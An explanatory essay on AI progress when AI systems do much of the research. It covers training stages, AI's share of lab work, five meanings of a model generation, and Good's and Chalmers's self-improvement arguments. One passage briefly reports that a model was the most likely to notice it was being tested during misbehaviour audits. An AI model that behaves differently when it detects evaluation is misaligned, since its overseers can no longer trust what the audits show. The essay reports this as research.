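# Model generations as a unit of AI progress when AI does the research

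## How a frontier model is made, and how much of the work AI now does

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Frontier models are the most capable of their day. Few companies can afford to build one, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the field. People have usually measured progress in model generations. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, and each was a new system that took a year or more to build. AI systems now do a large part of that work. Whether generations remain a useful unit of progress depends on what the work consists of and which parts people still do.

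### From a small experiment to a release

Researchers first try an idea, such as a new network design or a different mix of training text, on models small enough to train in hours or days. If the idea helps, they try it on larger models. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI lists the steps that have to go right: researchers design the improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrate the winning ideas into a core training run. This stage produces mostly code, measurements and a recipe for the next large run, and the small models themselves seldom matter afterwards. Staff continue to test ideas for the next model while the current one trains.

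Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of the large run. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of data. Engineers track its pretraining loss, which is the average of −log *p* over text the model has not seen, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. Companies seldom publish the length of these runs, but they take roughly several weeks to a few months on tens of thousands of chips or more. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights, so that engineers can restart after a hardware failure or go back to a point before something went wrong. Pretraining produces the base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet follow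 instructions reliably.

All training after that is post-training. Engineers train the base model on examples of good answers and on human judgements of which answer is better. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt (for example, by whether a program passes its tests), and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Post-training also takes weeks to months and produces its own checkpoints. Engineers can post-train the same base model more than once to make several products.

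Companies also post-train more than one model at a time. OpenAI's figures give a rare view of this. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on a class of models it calls Astra, after preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities. Over the following week, RL experiments on Astra lost 59.2% of their chips, while those on other classes of model gained 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. This implies that the other classes together had almost three times as much RL hardware as Astra before 7 August, though earlier restrictions had already cut Astra's share.

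A trained model on its own only turns an input into an output. To act in the world, it needs a scaffold, which is the software around it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls this the harness, and includes in it standing instructions, tool definitions, memory stores, skill libraries and stopping rules. A model that runs in a loop with tools and memory is an agent. Because a scaffold is ordinary text and code, engineers or the agent itself can rewrite it in hours, before or after release, without changing the model's weights.

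Testing overlaps with training, as the Astra case shows. Staff and outside evaluators typically spend days or weeks measuring what a checkpoint can do and looking for dangerous abilities. The model can go back to post-training if the results are bad. Testing produces a record of results and a choice of checkpoint to release.

The company's own staff start using a model before its release, sometimes well before. For example, a chart of code output in Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) marks separate dates for internal access to Claude Mythos Preview and for its release. The practice is common enough that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk assessment described in its *Progress Report* (2026). Staff can use a model to help build its successors from the day they get access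 to it. To release the model, the company puts one saved copy of the weights, with its scaffold, on servers that customers can reach. Those weights normally stay fixed until the company ships another version.

Real projects don't follow this sequence neatly. The research group Epoch AI catalogued more than sixty AI research tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It considered sorting them by training stage but decided against it, because some tasks, such as writing experiment code, recur at every stage and others fit none. It sorted them by activity instead: deciding what to do, designing it, building it, running it, analysing the results and communicating them. This division is also more useful for locating AI's contribution, which is very uneven across the six activities.

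### What AI does of this work

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that produce the next. AI now writes far more of the code. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gives about the same figure for his company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026).

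Output per person has also risen. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long recent code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have taken engineers without AI. It treats such estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. The same caution applies to Anthropic's figure, since some of the extra code is long-deferred cleanup that nobody would otherwise have done.

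Even a real eightfold gain in coding would not make research eight times faster. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If 80% of the work goes ten times faster, the total speed-up is about 3.6, and no further improvement in that 80% can take it past 5. Anthropic has already seen this effect, as human code review has become a bottleneck now that Claude produces so much of the code.

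Staff estimates are of limited help in finding the true figure. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that their output with Mythos Preview was about four times what it would have been without any AI model. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) was more critical of an earlier survey of model use, which Anthropic had cited in a February risk report. It found that the results offered little evidence about overall risk, given the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them. It also noted that, in its own past research, people's answers to such questions were poorly calibrated.

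Tests with a fixed task and a fixed score avoid that problem. Anthropic repeats one such test with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small language model on ordinary processors and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Jack Clark's *Automating AI Research* lists average speed-ups of 2.9 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 16.5 for Opus 4.5 in November, 30 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and 52 for Mythos Preview in April. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Clark co-founded Anthropic and co-wrote its June essay, so the two sources are not independent. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Comparing the models with each other and with the human is more reliable, and it shows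 that AI is now well ahead of people at one particular task, improving a program against a clear measure.

In another Anthropic experiment, published in April 2026, agents had more freedom. They worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in compute. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models at production scale.

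Choosing the next step is harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had gone off on a detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked it what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better suggestion. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestions 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic had picked these moments because the human's choice left room for improvement. On a separate set of 127 moments where the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. On a crude average of the 64% and 20% rates, the model would beat the researcher overall only if more than two thirds of all decisions were of the poor kind. The rise from 51% to 64% is real progress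 on a hard set of cases, but it is far from evidence that Claude has better judgement than the people it works for.

More recent figures from OpenAI show the same trend. By mid-August 2026, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. Before June, the ratio had been below one. OpenAI had earlier reported that median use of Codex in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Running time and tokens are inputs, however, and an hour of an agent's running time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but the supply of chips had grown as well. OpenAI also reported that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and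 that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

### Assistant, main workforce, sole builder

"Automated AI research" can mean that AI assists people who do most of the work, that AI does most of the work while people set the direction and check the results, or that AI designs and trains its successor unaided. ABC News found that some companies use "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for AI that builds better AI, to describe any contribution AI makes to improving models, while others use the term only when the process is fully autonomous.

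Epoch AI offers a finer scale for single tasks, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (autonomous). At level 2 AI "assists", at level 3 it "collaborates", doing large chunks under close human direction, and at level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) describes the company's own work in very similar terms. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development as of August, up from none in February. About 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration, a share that presumably includes the 26%, since the two add up to more than 100%. Some 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering.

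"AI does most of the work under human direction" is the best short description of the leading laboratories in late 2026, though people still direct most tasks closely and AI only assists in deciding what to work on. OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Nobody has shown an AI system that builds a frontier successor by itself. The nearest public test is PostTrainBench, in which agents post-train small open models to do better on a given benchmark. Clark reports that the best agents scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for the versions that human teams had made. Clark still puts the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but says it would work under human supervision. Chen and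 colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving AI and found that people still audit the outcome in nearly all of them. They add that outsiders see the laboratories' own practice only through what the laboratories publish.

That last point applies to most of the numbers above. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary" releases by companies. Giving outside evaluators access does not entirely solve this. METR judged in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Scripps News article *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But Anthropic redacted METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),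 removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Model generations were a convenient unit of progress when people finished and released one large model before starting the next. What does a generation measure if agents do most of the building, working on several lines of models at once with tools that improve between releases?

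## Five meanings of a model generation

The "next generation" of AI models can mean a new base model, a new version name, a large fixed increase in training compute, a jump in what models can do, or a model that an earlier model helped to build. For several years the choice of meaning hardly mattered, because each new GPT fit nearly all five. By 2026 the five meanings often referred to different models, and an argument could switch meanings partway through.

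### What each meaning counts

People who train models tend to count base models. A generation then consists of every model derived from one pretraining run, and a new generation begins when a company starts a fresh run from random weights. Post-training never begins a new generation, however much it changes what the model can do. One reason to count this way comes from Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, who argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the various methods of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Raschka (2026) similarly writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge to a task.

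Customers and journalists mostly count generations by version name, so a generation is whatever a company sells under one name or number. They can group everything from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 into one generation or count each release separately. The company alone decides when a new generation begins, and no fact about the model could prove that decision wrong.

Forecasters have often defined generations by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run takes. Each new generation uses a fixed multiple, usually 100, of the compute used for the last one. If training GPT-4 took *C*₄ operations, a run of *C* operations produces a model of generation 4 + log(*C*/*C*₄)/log 100. Ten times GPT-4's compute would give generation 4.5, and a hundred times would give generation 5. When GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that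 each half-step in the company's numbering meant roughly ten times more pretraining compute. The rule fits the early models fairly well. OpenAI published the compute for GPT-3, and the other figures below are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Year | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | about 2 × 10¹⁹ | |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | about 2 × 10²¹ | about 110 |
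| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | about 160 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | not published | about 2 × 10²⁵ | about 70 |

A generation can also be defined by capability alone, regardless of how the model was made. Given a measure of capability and a step size *d*, a new generation begins when a model scores at least *d* points above the model that opened the previous one. The usual measure is a capabilities index, a single score fitted to results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's version, the ECI, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Anthropic has an internal version called the AECI. There is no agreed value of *d*, but people who call a model "a generation ahead" usually mean a gap like the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

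Lastly, a generation can be a position in a line of descent. Model B comes one generation after model A if A did a substantial share of the engineering or research that produced B, even if B inherits none of A's weights. If several models contributed, B's generation number is one more than the highest of theirs. Most arguments about AI that improves itself rely on this meaning.

### Why one word was enough until GPT-4

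Each step in OpenAI's numbering from GPT-2 to GPT-4 brought a new base model, roughly a hundred times more compute and a large jump in capability. GPT-2 could write a few paragraphs of plausible prose, and GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%.

These changes came together because they all followed from an increase in compute. The recipe stayed roughly the same (a larger network of the same general type, trained on more text), so compute was the main thing OpenAI could change to get a better model. A much larger run meant pretraining from the beginning. Loss fell so predictably with compute that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Models that predicted text better also did better on most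 tests, and a model that had cost so much and was visibly better got a new number. Anything else that improved models substantially would break this pattern.

The five meanings never matched perfectly. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a new name and a clear gain in ability without a hundredfold increase in compute. A count by descent would have put every model through GPT-4 in the first generation, because people did nearly all the work of building them. GPT-2 was of no use in building GPT-3, and OpenAI used GPT-4 as a grader only in part of GPT-4's own safety training.

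### Where the meanings come apart

The break came in 2024, with models that companies trained through large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are the clearest examples. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss with Anthropic's capability scores. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to Pachocki, who had proposed loss as a basis for common limits on AI development. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on the AECI. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. GPT-4.5 is therefore the larger advance in base model, while o3 is the larger advance in capability.

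The same thing happened at Anthropic. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's post, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, while their AECI scores rise from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. A shared base is the most likely explanation for equal loss across three releases in eight months, though equal loss does not prove it. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data, so their figures are not comparable.

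Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR's researchers that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that uses them better would score higher on benchmarks that allow long answers, even if its base model had hardly changed. The hypothesis fits o1 and o3 well, since OpenAI trained them to make better use of additional output tokens.

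OpenAI's version numbers match its base models even less closely. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes data that Pachocki published in November, which give the base-model loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) have similar losses. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, released fourteen months apart, are also close. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning.

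The comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5.2 may be flawed because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz notes that the published figures may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so its tokens tend to cover more text. That would raise the average loss per token even for a model that predicted the text equally well, so GPT-5.2 would be further ahead of GPT-4 than it looks. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 both came after the change, so that pair is safer evidence. The difference in capability between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 is not in doubt. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 an ECI score of about 152, with an uncertainty range of 149 to 157. GPT-4o, which came more than a year after GPT-4, scores 127 on Anthropic's version of the index.

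If both comparisons hold, the first digit in OpenAI's names is a poor guide to the base model, because GPT-5.2's loss is similar to GPT-4's and clearly different from GPT-5.5's. OpenAI's largest pretraining improvement since GPT-4.5 came partway through the GPT-5 series, starting with GPT-5.3 on Mowshowitz's reading.

A single name can also cover several models. GPT-5 was a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes as a "unified system". OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* calls GPT-5.2 the latest "model family" in the series. In other cases one model has several names. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5, according to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

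Anthropic's releases of 9 November 2026 are an even plainer case. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and offers Mythos to organisations that work in those fields and apply for access. The releases count as two new models by name, but as one by any of the other four meanings.

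Training compute also no longer tracks the other meanings of a generation. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, despite its higher version number. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, in many cases much less, and that some of these models advanced the frontier. That limit is about five times the estimate for GPT-4, which corresponds to generation 4.35 on the formula above. By compute, most of the year's Claude models would therefore be in GPT-4's generation or less than halfway to the next, although Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on the AECI. Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have contributed more to capability than larger training runs have.

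One could correct the compute count by using effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Training logs don't record that gain, so researchers infer it from how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same loss or score. A generation of effective compute is therefore mostly an indirect measure of a better base model or a more capable one.

A count by name leaves out unreleased models. 机器之心 lists three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, with AECI scores of 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. The November model scores 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, a bigger gap than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Its loss is 0.225, compared with 0.237 for Fable 5.2. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November, with a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for its best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

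However, an internal model is not always a new base model. Anthropic's August model had a loss of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2 three months later, and may have been an early version of it. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) makes a similar guess about a chart in METR's redacted report on Anthropic. Two of the unnamed models in the chart have the same dates as public ones, so dprkay thinks they are other checkpoints of the same pretrained model. They differ from the public models by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at METR's fitted rate. Outsiders can't check either guess.

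In the table, the entries under descent show how much of the work earlier AI models did. They are rough because no company has published this figure for each model.

| Case | Base model | Version name | Training compute | Capability | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 | New each time | New each time | About 100 times more each time | Large jumps | Negligible |
| GPT-4o to o3 | Loss almost unchanged | New | Not published | Up 22 points | Slight |
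| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | New, lower loss | Half-step | About 10 times more | Moderate jump | Slight |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 | New, similar loss | New | Not published | Large jump | Some help with code |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | Lower loss | Same series | Not published | Higher | More help with code |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | Loss unchanged | New | Not published | Up 10.5 points | Slight |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | The same | Two names | The same | The same, apart from safeguards | The same |
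| Fable 5.2 to the November internal model | Lower loss | None | Not published | Up 6.9 points | Substantial |

### Three tests of a useful unit

A model generation is a useful unit of progress if its boundaries match real changes in how companies make models, if models in the same generation resemble one another, and if knowing a model's generation helps to predict something else about it. None of the five meanings now does well on all three criteria.

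Generations defined by new base models have the clearest boundaries, because a pretraining run is a large, discrete event that a company can schedule or put off. When Anthropic decided to slow down in November 2026, it announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. This definition is weaker at grouping similar models. Models that share a base have much of their knowledge in common, but if GPT-4o and o3 share a base, a single generation spans 22 points on the AECI. Kaplan thinks a model's loss usually sets a minimum for its abilities but no maximum, so someone who knows the base model can predict roughly the least its descendants will be able to do.

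The base may predict behaviour too. Anthropic post-trained Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 in the same batch, then ran automated audits to score how often each model misbehaved. 机器之心 gives the scores as 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, where lower is better, so the models with stronger bases behaved better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice it was being tested. The version numbers in this batch don't track the base or the post-training, since the three models numbered 5.5 differ in size and strength of base, and Fable 5.2 went through the same post-training as they did.

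Version names fail on boundaries and often on resemblance, but they predict more than one might expect. Within one company's line, a higher number nearly always means a newer and better model, and Anthropic's gains between versions in 2026 were surprisingly even. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 scored 4.8 more than Fable 5.1. Loss fell by 0.002 over the first interval and by 0.011 over the second, so equal steps in version number and nearly equal gains in capability came with very unequal progress in pretraining. Two intervals are a small sample, and Anthropic has no obligation to keep to the pattern.

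The hundredfold compute step used to be the best available predictor of a model's capabilities, because the training recipe was stable. It now puts GPT-4 close to models that can do a day's work unaided, so it no longer groups models with similar abilities. The boundaries were always a convention. Nothing special happens to a model at exactly a hundred times the compute, and OpenAI's own steps varied from about 70 to 160 times. Compute still matters because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it, and Kaplan describes it as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. But the size of one training run is no longer a good measure of the total compute that went into a model.

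Defining a generation as a step on a capabilities index has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Two models with the same score are alike in overall ability by construction, and the score predicts results on other benchmarks because it summarises results that tend to rise and fall together. But it doesn't show how either model was developed, and it averages over real differences. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found none in an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Unless models arrive in jumps, calling 20 points a generation adds no information, and "20 points" would be clearer.

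In principle, defining generations by descent gives a real boundary between models that people built and models that AI built. In practice, the boundary depends on what share of the work counts as substantial, and it is harder to draw because laboratories use several models at once. Models in a generation defined this way need not resemble one another. Descent might predict how quickly the next generation arrives, if better models are better at building their successors, but nobody has yet tested this by comparing successive generations.

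### Species and decades

A defender of generations could reply that many useful units are fuzzy. Biologists have argued for more than a century over what a species is, yet they still use the word routinely. Historians write about the 1960s without thinking that society changed on 1 January 1960.

"Generation" is a fuzzy unit, like "species" in biology. Biologists can define a species by interbreeding, by form or by ancestry. For birds and mammals these definitions mostly agree, so a zoologist can say "species" without choosing among them. For bacteria, which reproduce by dividing and pass genes to unrelated neighbours, the definitions often disagree, and microbiologists often use a stated threshold of genetic similarity instead. "Generation" worked for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 much as "species" works for birds. The models of 2026 are more like bacteria, so it makes sense to state which definition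 is in use and give the number.

A decade is an arbitrary unit, but everyone agrees when it starts and how long it lasts. A model generation could likewise be defined as a hundredfold increase in compute or a fixed number of index points. Version numbers can't define it consistently, because companies change what a step in the numbering means from one release to the next. This does little harm in casual talk, since anyone who hears "GPT-5 generation" knows roughly which year and which products the speaker means. It does more harm in a forecast that multiplies the gain per generation by the number of generations, because both figures have to use the same definition of a generation.

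### Reasoning training, marketing or automated research

Most of the confusion over what counts as a generation arose before AI systems began taking over the work. The gap between loss and capability opened with o1 and o3, in 2024 and early 2025, when Claude still wrote very little of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI also finds that capabilities began to improve faster at about the time that reasoning models appeared. People devised three changes that may explain this: scaling up reinforcement learning, giving models more compute at the time of use, and having them produce reasoning tokens. Companies made all three within a few months, so Epoch AI warns against too simple an explanation.

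Marketing causes most of the remaining confusion over names, including the "Pro" tiers and the decision to call one release GPT-5 and a later, larger change to the base model GPT-5.5. The Fable and Mythos names have more to do with safety policy. None of these naming choices required AI to do the research.

Automated research is a more plausible cause of the more frequent releases in 2026. The newsletter Natural 20 (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 followed GPT-5.4 by about six weeks, and describes this as the pace of product releases rather than model releases. Two sceptics on LessWrong think that ordinary causes explain much of the year's progress. One of them, nostalgebraist, argues in a late 2026 entry in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that OpenAI's and Anthropic's capability trends each became about twice as steep once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025.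 Nobody credited agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's speed-up could have the same cause as OpenAI's, reasoning training, a year later.

The other sceptic, gw (2026), addresses base models in *gw's Shortform*, pointing out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that its president described GPT-5.5, known internally as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and applied a backlog of ideas that people had developed, using computing power that was already available. This is persuasive for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI's researchers were still putting in more workdays than their agents until June 2026, after that model's release. It is less persuasive for the models that followed, which OpenAI built with far more help from agents. OpenAI's troubles also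 cannot explain the trend at Anthropic, where Techkoll reports that METR sees a similar though less distinct acceleration in the loss curve.

Automated research has most clearly affected descent, the only one of the five meanings that hardly applied when OpenAI built GPT-4. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's model research and development, and the company's two strongest internal models date from the following three months. Claude's share of the work was by then large enough that these models could count as a new generation in this sense, depending on what share one considers substantial.

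## Generations in the argument that AI will improve itself

The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that one AI could build a better one, which would build a better one still, and the philosopher David Chalmers turned the idea into a formal argument in 2010. Both concluded that machine intelligence could go far beyond human intelligence soon after machines become better than people at designing machines. Both described the process as a series of separate machines, each designing the next. AI development in 2026 doesn't look much like that, so it matters whether the argument still works without a series of separate machines.

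### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

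Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spells out a step that Good left implicit. If people designed the first such machine, and it is better than people at designing machines, then it can design a machine better than itself. The same holds for the machine it designs, and so on. Chalmers distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

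1. There will be AI (within centuries).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ (within decades).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (within decades).

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as nuclear war, lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

Neither of Chalmers's first two premises requires AI to build anything. He supports the first mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it. The second relies on people finding an AI-building method that they can keep improving.

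Chalmers's argument for the third premise uses generations. AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is its designer, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Chalmers assumes that each AIₙ will create an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ. After *n* generations the total gain is at least *n*δ, so a long enough series will pass any level of intelligence, including AI++.

The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought critics would do best to attack this thesis. He later answered 26 commentaries on his paper in *The Singularity: A Reply*, and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

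The thesis could easily be false. Suppose one generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the next gains 5%, the one after that 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. So even if each machine can improve on itself, an intelligence explosion does not "unquestionably" follow, as Good said it would.

The three premises also leave open how long a generation takes. Chalmers treats speed as a separate question and gives an example that combines gains in speed and intelligence. A machine needs two years of subjective time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first generation takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and an infinite number of generations fit into four years. Three months before the end, there have been four generations and intelligence has risen by only 46% in total.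 The twentieth generation arrives about two minutes before the end. The explosion in this example comes almost entirely from the assumption that the interval keeps halving, and Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would eventually stop the halving.

### The argument without steps

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad says that singularity hypotheses have three components: a quantity, a claim that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will cause a discontinuity in human history. None of these requires separate generations, since smooth growth could also cause a discontinuity in history.

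In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply economists' standard description of smooth growth of this kind to algorithmic efficiency, *A*, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. They report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, *A* grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

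In its simplest form, their model is

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *A*^*E*

where *k* depends on inputs that the model holds fixed, such as staff and chips. The exponent *E* is an elasticity, the percentage change in the rate of improvement when *A* rises by 1%. It is the sum of two effects. The first is the direct effect of past progress on further progress, which is weak if the easy ideas have already gone. The second is the feedback through AI itself, since a higher *A* makes models more capable and more capable models find more improvements. The strength of this feedback is the product of those two links, so it can be weak because either of them is.

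Dividing both sides by *A* gives a growth rate of *k* · *A*^(*E* − 1). If *E* is below 1, growth slows as *A* rises. If *E* is 1, growth is exponential, and if it is above 1, growth speeds up with no increase in staff or chips. Suppose *A* starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 100% a year. With *E* = 0.5, it reaches 4 after two years, by which time the growth rate has halved. With *E* = 1, it reaches about 7.4. With *E* = 1.5, it goes to infinity at the end of the two years.

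Growth that goes to infinity in finite time is called hyperbolic. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that friction in real, finite systems typically slows growth long before then, producing an S-shaped curve. Cunningham and colleagues expect *E* to fall if research runs short of an input that AI can't replace.

The argument's conclusion therefore holds without generations, but only on the condition that *E* is above 1. Capability accelerates by itself for as long as that is true. Cunningham and colleagues still introduce the feedback loop as the effect of better models on "the next generation of models", but their equations do not use generations as a unit.

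*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the threshold with a toy model. In the model, a fixed stock of chips can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency goes to infinity in the eighth month. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The threshold is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. The doublings here only measure gains in efficiency, and Forethought stresses that its analysis doesn't depend on any sudden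 jumps in capability.

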